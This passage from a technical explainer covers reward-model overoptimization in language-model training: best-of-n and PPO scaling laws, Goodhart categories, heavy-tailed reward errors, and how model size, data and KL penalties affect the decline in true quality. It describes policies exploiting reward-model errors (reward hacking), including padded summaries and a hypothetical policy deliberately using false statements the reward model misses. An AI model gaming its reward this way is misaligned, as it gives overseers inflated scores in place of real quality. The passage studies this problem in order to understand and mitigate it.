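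The second peak in this example is also sensitive to the fit. If β falls from 0.10 to 0.09, the best-of-n peak moves from 6.25 to 7.7 nats, but the reinforcement-learning peak moves from 20 to 35, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. A small error in the coefficients can therefore put the predicted peak of a PPO run far from the real one. The curve is flat near its peak, though, which reduces the reward lost by stopping at the wrong point.

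### The advance prediction

A formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many smooth curves, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues ran a stronger test by checking the formula against new data. They chose its form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curves fitted to the earlier data, when extended, matched the new measurements well. They describe this as "a true advance prediction".

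The law is written in d, which rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 when n increases sixtyfold. The prediction therefore reaches only about 30% further than the data behind it, so the test is less severe than it looks from the increase in n. With the invented coefficients above, gold reward would fall by only 7% over that range. The paper shows the match in a chart and gives no numerical error.

They ran a similar check for reinforcement learning, fitting the coefficients at low divergence and extending the curve to higher divergence. But this time they had chosen the form of the law after looking at the full runs. The check can show that the coefficients stay stable along a run, but it cannot rule out that the researchers picked the logarithm because it suited this data.

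The PPO runs also used mostly default settings, and Gao and colleagues say that other settings might produce different trends.

### Known flaws in the formulas

The reinforcement-learning law cannot be right for very small changes to the policy. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without bound, so the curve starts from zero gold reward with an infinite slope. This contradicts the limit of 1.41 standard deviations per unit of d. The contradiction matters little in practice, because with the invented coefficients the law exceeds the limit only below about 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

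Gao and colleagues would have preferred a law with a finite slope and tried two alternatives. The first was

R = d (α − β log(1 + d))

which has slope α at the origin but extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant is possible but adds a third coefficient. The second alternative was a power law,

R = d (α − β d^γ)

which also has a finite slope and a third coefficient, the exponent γ. The best fits gave small values of γ, and a power law with a small exponent is nearly the same as a logarithm, because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ approaches zero. The researchers therefore kept the logarithm, which needs only two coefficients.

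The power law also connects the two laws, since it is the best-of-n law when γ = 1 and practically the reinforcement-learning law when γ is close to 0. Gao and colleagues suspected a deeper theoretical explanation for the formulas but did not derive either law from first principles.

The study also found no formula that fitted the proxy reward well. For best-of-n, proxy reward is almost a straight line against d, but it bends slightly and a linear fit failed. Fitting the gold-reward formulas to proxy reward gave much smaller values of β, as expected for a score that keeps rising. For both methods, however, the fitted curves fell below the actual proxy reward at higher divergences.

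The laws can therefore predict how good a policy will be in the synthetic setting, but they can't reliably predict the size of the proxy-gold gap, which requires predicting both rewards. A developer without a gold reward also can't determine the coefficients α and β from the proxy reward and KL divergence observed during training, because fitting them also requires measurements of true quality.

### PPO and best-of-n compared

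PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and before gold reward began to fall. The 2020 comparisons had already suggested this. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method searches. Best-of-n chooses among the initial policy's outputs, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the last one, so the changes accumulate.

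*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the view that PPO uses KL divergence inefficiently. The paper derives the largest possible reward gain for a given KL divergence, then compares real methods with this limit on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, a more recent reinforcement-learning algorithm, stayed well below it. The exact limit depends on the KL divergence in both directions between the optimized and initial policies, not on d alone.

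In its April 2022 post, OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. That figure does not apply to best-of-n, and OpenAI cautioned in the same post that "not all nats are equal". In the invented example, at 10 nats, best-of-n is well past its peak while PPO is still improving.

A policy's KL divergence from the initial policy can rise without changing its reward-model scores. Suppose the initial policy opens one answer in 1,000 with a certain polite phrase, and the optimized policy opens every answer with it. This habit alone adds 6.9 nats (log 1,000) of KL divergence, more than best-of-1,000 would. If the phrase affects neither reward model's score, the policy is no better and no more overoptimized than before.

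Gao and colleagues computed the best-of-n divergence with a formula that Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound. The formula can overestimate the divergence for questions with very short answers, and the InstructGPT prompts include some of these, so the true divergence at large n may be somewhat lower than the paper's charts show. If so, the gap between the two methods is even wider.

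Best-of-n and PPO look much more alike when the researchers plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL divergence. PPO still starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a bigger rise in proxy reward for the same gain in gold reward. Later it peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n, the reverse of the invented example. On this evidence, a developer would choose best-of-n for a small improvement at low divergence and PPO for the highest quality attainable against a given proxy.

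Proxy reward therefore works better than KL divergence for comparing amounts of optimization across methods. Both methods select for proxy reward directly, but Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for it. A reader commenting on leogao's Alignment Forum post asked whether the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how varied they are, would give similar curves. One of the paper's authors expected similar but noisier results and a poorer fit, but had no data at hand to check.

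## Why does quality rise and then fall?

A reward model is most reliable on the kind of text that labelers compared, and optimization moves the policy away from that text. In the 2020 overoptimization test, the policy moved very far from it. Stiennon and colleagues published records of what rm3, the early reward model in that test, was trained on and which errors the later reward models still made.

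### What rm3 had learned from

The label counts in the paper's appendix add up to 47,145 comparisons for rm3. In 38,160 of these (81%), labelers chose between summaries that came from supervised models or from the human-written references. Each of the other 8,985 included at least one summary from a policy lightly optimized against a reward model. The most optimized policies in the data were a best-of-63 policy, 3.2 nats from its supervised baseline, and a PPO policy, 1.8 nats from its own. In the test, rm3 scored summaries from policies up to 250 nats away.

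At 3.2 nats, a typical summary is about 25 times as probable as it was under the baseline, so labelers who had read thousands of baseline summaries had probably seen others like it. At 250 nats, it is more than 10^108 times as probable. The baseline would almost never write such a summary, and no labeler had ever marked one down, so rm3's scores for these summaries were extrapolated from ordinary ones.

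The final reward models' training data had better coverage, including 9,581 comparisons involving the PPO policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats. This may be why the final policies could move 14 and 18 nats and still write good summaries. But the later reward models also had better training settings and cleaner data, so the records don't show whether coverage was the reason.

### Errors within the familiar range

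Reward models also misjudge ordinary summaries. Stiennon and colleagues tested the final reward models on pairs of summaries where one was better by design. Some pairs came from labelers' small edits, separated here by their effect on length, and others were artificial.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3-billion model picks the better one | 6.7-billion model picks the better one | People pick the better one |
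|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved by an edit that lengthens it | Original | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Improved by an edit that shortens it | Original | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Post title | Post title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% | not tested |
| Reference summary | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% | not tested |

The reward models showed a bias towards length. They did about as well as people when the improved summary was longer, but at least 10 points worse when it was shorter. The figures in the table come from the appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones for edits that shortened the summary, 62.6% for the larger model and 76.4% for people.

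The researchers added "What should I do?" only to summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. In about two-thirds of cases, the smaller model still preferred the version with the question. This may be because most of the posts in its training data concern relationships and their writers often want advice, so a summary that ends with a question has usually kept the post's purpose. The larger model mostly avoided this error, but it was much worse at rejecting the doubled title. A bigger reward model therefore makes fewer errors on average, but not fewer of every kind.

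Overvaluing requests for advice may also explain the pleas for help in the 250-nat summaries. Those summaries were optimized against rm3, a reward model the same size as the smaller final model and trained on much of the same data. Stiennon and colleagues did not run these tests on rm3, so this explanation is a guess.

### Agreement before and after optimization

The larger reward model agreed with labelers less often on optimized summaries, as expected if optimization exploits a reward model's errors. It picked the labeler's choice in 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline, but in only 62.3% of pairs from the policy trained against it.

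This drop may partly reflect harder comparisons rather than damage from optimization, because labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%. Two summaries from the optimized policy are often both good and similar, which makes it harder for anyone to choose between them.

This effect can be estimated roughly by assuming that every pair is equally hard and that each labeler picks the more popular summary with probability p. Two labelers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 70.8% implies that p is about 82%, and agreement of 60.4% implies that p is about 73%. Even a judge who always picked the more popular summary would match a single labeler 82% of the time before optimization and 73% afterwards. This 9-point drop is slightly larger than the reward model's 7-point drop.

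Few pairs had labels from several people, so the fall in labeler agreement is uncertain. The standard errors are 2.6 points before optimization and 5.9 after, so the 10-point fall has a standard error of about 6. Harder comparisons could explain all or only part of the reward model's decline.

These agreement rates also cannot reveal a flaw that all of a policy's summaries share. If every summary ends with the same needless plea, the plea adds about the same amount to both scores in a pair and doesn't change which one is higher. A reward model could therefore rank a policy's summaries well against one another and still overrate all of them. Comparisons with summaries from outside the policy, such as the references in the overoptimization test, can reveal the overrating.

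### Why the score rises with the square root of the divergence

The proxy reward in these experiments rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. This follows if the scores of the initial policy's outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Weighting each output by e^(r / KL coefficient), as the optimal penalized policy does, shifts the whole curve to the right by some amount m and leaves its width unchanged. For an output with score r, the logarithm of the new probability over the old is

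(2mr − m²) / (2σ²)

The optimized policy's outputs have an average score of m. Putting m in place of r gives the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence:

KL divergence = m² / (2σ²)

Solving for the gain gives

m = σ √(2 × KL divergence) = 1.41 σ d

The 2022 formulas have to stay within this upper limit. Doubling the gain requires four times the divergence, because high scores become rarer at an increasing rate towards the edge of a bell curve.

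Best-of-n gives nearly the same answer. The share of draws more than z standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−z²/2). The best of n draws lies about where that share is 1/n, so z is roughly √(2 log n). For large n, the KL divergence is log n − 1.

Mroueh points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a better training algorithm cannot exceed this limit. The exact limit in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* uses the KL divergence in both directions, but the two divergences are equal for a shifted bell curve, so the formula here needs only one.

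The derivation applies to the score being optimized, which in practice is the proxy reward. The effect on true quality depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) divided the ways optimizing a proxy can fail into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used these categories to interpret their results.

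In **regressional Goodhart**, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise that raises the score. Two summaries may be equally good, but one contains a phrase that the reward model happens to overrate. The top-scoring summary of a hundred is likely to be good, but less good than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

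An **extremal** effect occurs when the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Ordinary summaries are usually better when they include more details from the post, so a reward model can learn that more detail is always good. A policy that keeps adding details eventually writes summaries too dense to follow. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimization leaves the typical range.

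In the **causal** case, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this relationship as non-causal. Suppose Reddit users who state their age also tend to write careful summaries. A reward model may learn to favor summaries that mention an age, but adding an age to a careless summary does not make it careful.

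In the **adversarial** case, somebody who knows about the proxy deliberately games it. A policy would do this if it worked out which false statements the reward model tends to miss and used them to score well. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their experiments too weak to do this, and they warn that their laws may not hold for models that can.

One flaw can fit more than one of these descriptions. The misplaced "What should I do?" is causal because adding a question does not improve the summary. It is also extremal because the habit works for advice posts but fails on a forum with few of them. Gao and colleagues treat causal effects as a generalization of regressional ones and expect both to look alike in their data.

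### Noise alone cannot cause a decline

For the regressional kind, Gao and colleagues prove a formula. Let X be the gold reward and Z the noise, independent of each other and both normally distributed, and let the proxy reward be X + Z. Among outputs with a proxy reward of c, the average gold reward is

mean of X + (c − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The final fraction is the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards divided by the variance of the proxy reward, which is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of one from the other. The formula also holds approximately when the noise isn't normal but stays within a narrow interval.

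If both means are 0 and both variances are 1, the fraction is one half. An output with a proxy reward of 3 then has an average gold reward of 1.5, so on average half of its proxy reward is noise.

If the noise variance were nine times the signal variance, only a tenth of the gain in proxy reward would be real. But this fraction is always positive and does not depend on how high the proxy reward is, so outputs with higher proxy rewards always have higher gold rewards on average. Regressional effects can therefore shrink the gain from optimization, but they cannot make the average gold reward fall.

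Under the same assumptions, both rewards rise linearly with d. With equal variances of 1, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1.41 and rises by 2 for each unit of d, while the gold reward rises by 1. Selecting by the gold reward itself would raise it by 1.41 per unit, so the shortfall grows steadily with d, but the gold reward keeps rising.

Gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect contributed to the fall.

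### How a small misjudgment can cause one

An invented example shows how an extremal effect produces a rise and a fall. Let f be the amount of detail in a summary, measured in standard deviations from the baseline's average. The reward model gives a score of f, but the true quality is

f − 0.1 f²

so detail helps at first and then gets in the way. Nearly all of the baseline's summaries have an f between −2 and 2, where the score is wrong by at most 0.4. Over the baseline's outputs, score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, and a test on ordinary summaries would show an excellent reward model.

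Optimization moves the average of f from 0 to m, which is 1.41d. Average quality rises by m − 0.1m², or in terms of d,

gain = d (1.41 − 0.2 d)

This formula has the same form as the 2022 law for best-of-n. Quality peaks at 12.5 nats and returns to the baseline level at 50 nats. The table compares this example with the case of pure noise, using variances of 1.

| KL divergence in nats | Proxy gain, noise only | Quality gain, noise only | Proxy gain, misjudged detail | Quality gain, misjudged detail |
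|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 12.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

At 1 nat, the reward model with the misjudgment looks better than the noisy one because a larger part of its predicted gain is real. By 50 nats, optimizing against it has returned the policy to its original quality.

The matching formula does not explain the best-of-n law. It could explain the law only if quality depended on detail in exactly this way, and many other relationships would give similar curves.

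Detail can also crowd out other things people care about. Gao and colleagues point to a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the features people value. Under certain conditions, optimizing such a proxy causes an unlimited loss, whichever optimization method is used. In toy environments, the curves look very similar to those of the 2022 study. Summaries must stay under 48 tokens, so every phrase that only raises the score leaves less room for the post's content. In the 250-nat summaries, the template takes up most of that room.

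### What α and β might mean

Gao and colleagues connect the kinds of Goodhart effect with the coefficients of their laws. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, and α is the slope of the linear part of the gold curve. They interpret the difference between these slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart. In the example with equal noise and signal, that would be 2 − 1 = 1. They expect extremal effects to be mostly responsible for β, the coefficient that bends the curve down. On this interpretation, a smaller β means the reward model is more robust on unfamiliar text.

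The 2022 experiments did not test this interpretation. The researchers fitted both coefficients to the same curves. They did not vary the noise while keeping the text equally unfamiliar, or the reverse, so they could not check whether each cause changes only its own coefficient. Any error that grows with distance would produce a positive β, whatever its cause.

The reading also works less well for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. In the reinforcement-learning law, R = d (α − β log d), the curve has no straight part, and α is the gold reward at 1 nat. If researchers measured divergence in bits, which are 0.69 nats each, the same curve would have a new α that includes a contribution from the old β. This makes α hard to identify with one particular cause. In the best-of-n law, a change of unit only rescales α.

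### When extreme errors are too common

The regressional formula assumes that very large errors in the reward are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) shows that if they are common enough, optimization can fail to improve quality, even when the errors are independent of quality.

Their argument depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws, in which this probability falls like a power of x such as 1/x³, are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

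Suppose a policy starts with an average reward of 0 and the aim is to raise this by at least 10 points at the smallest possible KL divergence. The construction in the proof has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of all outputs that score above t to 10/t. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add more than 10 points to the average.
3. Scale down the probability of the other outputs slightly, so that everything still sums to one.

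The divergence is roughly the new probability of the high-scoring group multiplied by the logarithm of how much that probability has grown. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. With a threshold of 1,000, raising the group's probability from one in a billion to 1% produces a divergence of about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, raising it to 0.01% produces only about 0.0025 nats. Both changes raise the average reward by more than 10 points, and a high enough threshold can bring the divergence for that gain as close to zero as desired.

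This does not work for light tails. If the chance of exceeding t fell as e^(−t), the KL divergence would stay near 10 nats for any high threshold. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it would be about 5,000 nats at a threshold of 1,000.

In the heavy-tailed case, true quality hardly changes. At a threshold of 100,000, the policy behaves as before in 9,999 answers out of 10,000, and an enormous error inflates the reward of the remaining one. As long as quality itself is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero guarantees that average quality stays near its initial level. A KL penalty cannot prevent reward from rising without a gain in quality, because the policy barely diverges from the initial one.

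The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together during training, in which case quality might improve too. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL budget. Once the reward is large, a policy can raise it further within the same budget by making its rare errors more extreme, and it loses little reward by giving up some quality elsewhere.

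Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can create an error when the real gains or losses are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system trained with capped profits and losses would receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a smaller one that already reaches the cap.

The problem extends beyond KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that picks at random among all outputs above a score threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to its initial level as the threshold rises. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang find in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. With normally distributed errors,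 they find only a very weak Goodhart effect.

Heavy-tailed independent errors can therefore make quality rise and then fall. Moderately high scores come mostly from good outputs, while the highest scores come almost entirely from average outputs with huge errors. But these errors can only bring quality back to its starting point. The summaries at 250 nats are almost certainly worse than those of the supervised baseline, so these errors cannot be the whole explanation.

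### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They could measure only the distribution of rewards, because measuring errors requires knowing the true quality. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, though in unusual cases heavy tails in error and quality can cancel each other out.

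They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The Pythia rewards on random tokens and the Starling rewards on Llama's texts were both close to normally distributed. The evidence was ambiguous for Starling's rewards on random tokens, which had one outlier and a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, although a standard estimator of tail thickness was consistent with a light tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because reinforcement learning doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

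Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it in only 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of divergence. The average reward would rise by about 0.02 points, far less than ordinary selection gains for the same divergence. (The paper prints 0.026, but multiplying its numbers gives 0.019.)

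These measurements suggest that the catastrophic case is unlikely for these two models, but they do not rule it out. The researchers did not search every possible token sequence, and a stronger search might find higher rewards. The 16,000 Llama texts cover about as much of the reward tail as best-of-16,000 sampling would reach, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.7 nats. Reinforcement learning can go much further.

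Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing the KL penalty towards zero raises the optimal policy's quality without bound. Overoptimization should not happen under these conditions, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make the text worse. Alternatively, they suggest that the open models might have heavy tails that a better search would find, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors where the open ones do not.

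The example of misjudged detail fits their preferred explanation. The error in that example, 0.1f², is light-tailed but largest where detail has done the most harm, and quality eventually falls below its initial level.

Dependence between error and quality can cause a decline even when errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. These assumptions imply that outputs scoring at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those scoring at least 3 average only 0.34. Excellent outputs are so rare that mediocre ones with large positive errors outnumber them among the highest scores. Average quality stays below 1 however strong the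 selection, whereas it would rise indefinitely if the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which cites Kwa and colleagues, formalizes Goodhart's law without assuming that error and goal are independent. Kwa and colleagues call for research into why outputs with large errors tend to be poor. They suggest it may be possible to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to anything people care about. A policy that exploited those errors would waste some of the optimization, but its answers would not get worse as a result.

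## What postpones the decline?

A policy can move further from its starting point before its quality falls if the reward model has fewer errors that optimization can exploit. Developers can reduce those errors by making the reward model larger or training it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of both in their synthetic setting.

### Larger reward models

To study the effect of proxy size, the researchers kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The coefficients of the two laws changed roughly logarithmically with proxy size, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed a coefficient by about the same amount. As the proxy grew, β fell for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size,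 so the whole effect of size was in β.

In the reinforcement-learning law, α is the gold reward at 1 nat. A constant α therefore means that small and large reward models produce about the same gain by that point, and that a larger one helps more only under stronger optimization. The table shows the effect of a falling β when α is 0.25, the value in the earlier invented example.

| β | Gold reward at 1 nat | KL divergence at the peak, in nats | Gold reward at the peak |
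|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 8.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 70 | 0.67 |

If the trend is logarithmic, each step down this table requires the same proportional increase in size. The second step moves the peak much further than the first because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because β would reach zero at some finite size and gold reward would then never fall.

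The largest proxies may also look more robust than they are, because they are closest in size to the gold model and probably share more of its errors. With human judges, β might fall more slowly as proxies grow.

Stiennon and colleagues had studied size with human labels in 2020, but they measured accuracy, not resistance to optimization. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model's size raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. At these rates, going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters adds about 4 points, and matching that gain with data alone would take about fifteen times as many comparisons. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single human, so accuracy had limited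 room to improve.

Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with higher accuracy on ordinary pairs also tend to have a later peak, though higher accuracy doesn't guarantee this. They hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. They compared held-out loss with the gold reward of best-of-1,000 and found "some weak evidence" for this hypothesis. Best-of-1,000 is only 5.9 nats from the initial policy, so the comparison provides little evidence about heavy optimization.

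### More comparisons

More comparison data raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and Gao and colleagues proposed no formula for the effect of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

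A reward model trained on few comparisons also takes few training steps, which could have explained the threshold. To check, the researchers trained proxies on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, brought it to 0.655. The extra passes did not change the gold reward after optimization, while the extra data raised it substantially. At least near the threshold, therefore, more training on the same labels cannot replace more labels.

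The figure of 2,000 is probably specific to this setup. Larger proxies did not need substantially less data than small ones to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be an artifact, since it contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

### How much can a given amount of data buy?

Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula for data in 2026. According to their law, the largest attainable gain in gold reward grows as

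√( the smaller of K and log M )

where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from. The law comes from a simplified model of the problem, in which optimization amounts to selecting one answer from many.

The model has a large set of possible answers. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. The training data are M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen independently of the rewards and the later prompt. The initial policy picks an admissible answer independently of its reward, so its average reward is the mean of the distribution. The optimized policy uses the comparisons to pick an answer, but has to stay within K nats of the initial policy.

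The KL budget limits the gain to σ√(2K), by the inequality given earlier for any optimized policy. The limit from the data has a separate proof:

1. The comparisons reveal nothing about an answer that appears in none of them, so picking such an answer yields the mean on average.
2. The policy can therefore gain only from answers that do appear. M comparisons contain at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM are admissible on average.
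3. At best, the policy picks the admissible answer with the highest reward among these. Let Z be the amount by which this reward exceeds the mean, or 0 if it does not exceed it.

For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × excess reward) over the admissible answers that appear in comparisons. Each term of that sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), because the rewards are normally distributed. Hence

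mean of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2)

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

mean of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM) / t + t σ² / 2

The right-hand side has the same form as the limit from the KL budget, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Choosing the best t and combining the two limits gives

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

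Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit with well-chosen comparisons. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. With 1,000 comparisons, this ranks 44 answers. The policy then draws about e^K of the admissible answers at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the highest-ranked one. Its gain approaches the same expression as the limit, but with log(p√(2M)) as the data term. Since log √M is half of log M, the upper limit is at most about √2 times the guaranteed gain. The gain grows in the same way when labels are noisy, as long as each answer is compared often enough for its share of wins to reveal its rank.

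### What the law implies for a KL budget

Raising the KL budget K beyond roughly log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons, does not increase the attainable gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the budget near that value. Doubling the useful budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, because log M² is 2 log M. If p is 1 and the constants are left out, the useful budget is 6.9 nats with 1,000 comparisons and 13.8 nats with a million. That increase raises the attainable gain by only 41%, because the gain grows with the square root of the budget. Doubling the data from 30,000 to 60,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 3%.

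A developer using PPO can't apply the law's limit in nats directly, because it assumes a policy that uses its divergence as efficiently as possible, and PPO's policies don't. The 2020 summarization project had about 65,000 comparisons, a number whose natural logarithm is 11.1, yet its two main policies wrote good summaries at 14 and 18 nats.

The law sets a ceiling but does not by itself explain why gold reward falls. The proof that the ceiling is attainable uses a proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Under any policy that uses only those comparisons and the prompt, this proxy's average reward equals the average gold reward. As the proxy is optimized harder, the gain levels off and does not fall. Gold reward declines only if the proxy scores some answers higher than the evidence supports, as a neural network can when it extrapolates to unfamiliar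 text.

The model also leaves out most of what makes reward models useful. Its rewards are independent, so a comparison between two answers gives no information about a third. A real reward model can learn from a few hundred comparisons that people dislike answers in the wrong language, and apply this to any number of new answers. The probability p represents this kind of generalization only crudely. The theorem therefore does not prove a limit for real reward models, and the case for the law depends on how well it fits experiments.

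### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each, and paired the answers, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons, from two prompts. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

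For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M explained 57.1%, so returns to data diminish much faster than √M would imply. A line in log M did almost as well as √log M, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels, at 95.4% against 95.1%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M is almost a straight line in log M, so the two are hard to tell apart. Statistical tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

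The researchers repeated the test by reweighting sampled answers to approximate ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, and got similar fits. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation. The abstract gives a range of 97% to 99%, which matches only the noiseless runs.

Each fit has a free intercept and slope, so it tests the shape of the growth, not the height of the predicted ceiling. The fits also cover only the best gold reward, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice to set the KL budget near log(pM) still rests on the theory. However, the law fitted even though its derivation assumes a normal distribution and the gold rewards were visibly skewed for the four prompts the researchers examined. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future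 work.

### Does a KL penalty help?

A KL penalty leaves the reward model unchanged but holds the policy closer to the text on which that model is most reliable. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL coefficients. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the KL coefficient. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, so it worked like stopping an unpenalized run early.

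The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. This makes sense, because it discourages changes that increase the divergence without earning any reward. But the gold reward did not measurably increase, so the gap between the two widened.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings of the training procedure. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also makes the policy diverge more slowly from the initial one. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

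Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, later repeated the synthetic design with openly available models and flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model, they needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate the decline, and the policy ended with a substantially lower gold reward than it did under weaker penalties. Stopping training too early would also leave the gold reward lower. They compared policies after a fixed number of training steps rather than at equal divergence, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the claim that a penalty leaves the curve unchanged.

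If a penalty only stops the run early, its usefulness depends on choosing the right coefficient, and the developer cannot tell from the proxy reward which one is right. Coefficients from other projects are a poor guide because a coefficient's effect depends on the reward's scale and the length of training. The developer still has to measure true quality at several divergences, as the 2020 researchers did with their labelers.

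### Fresh labels, in theory

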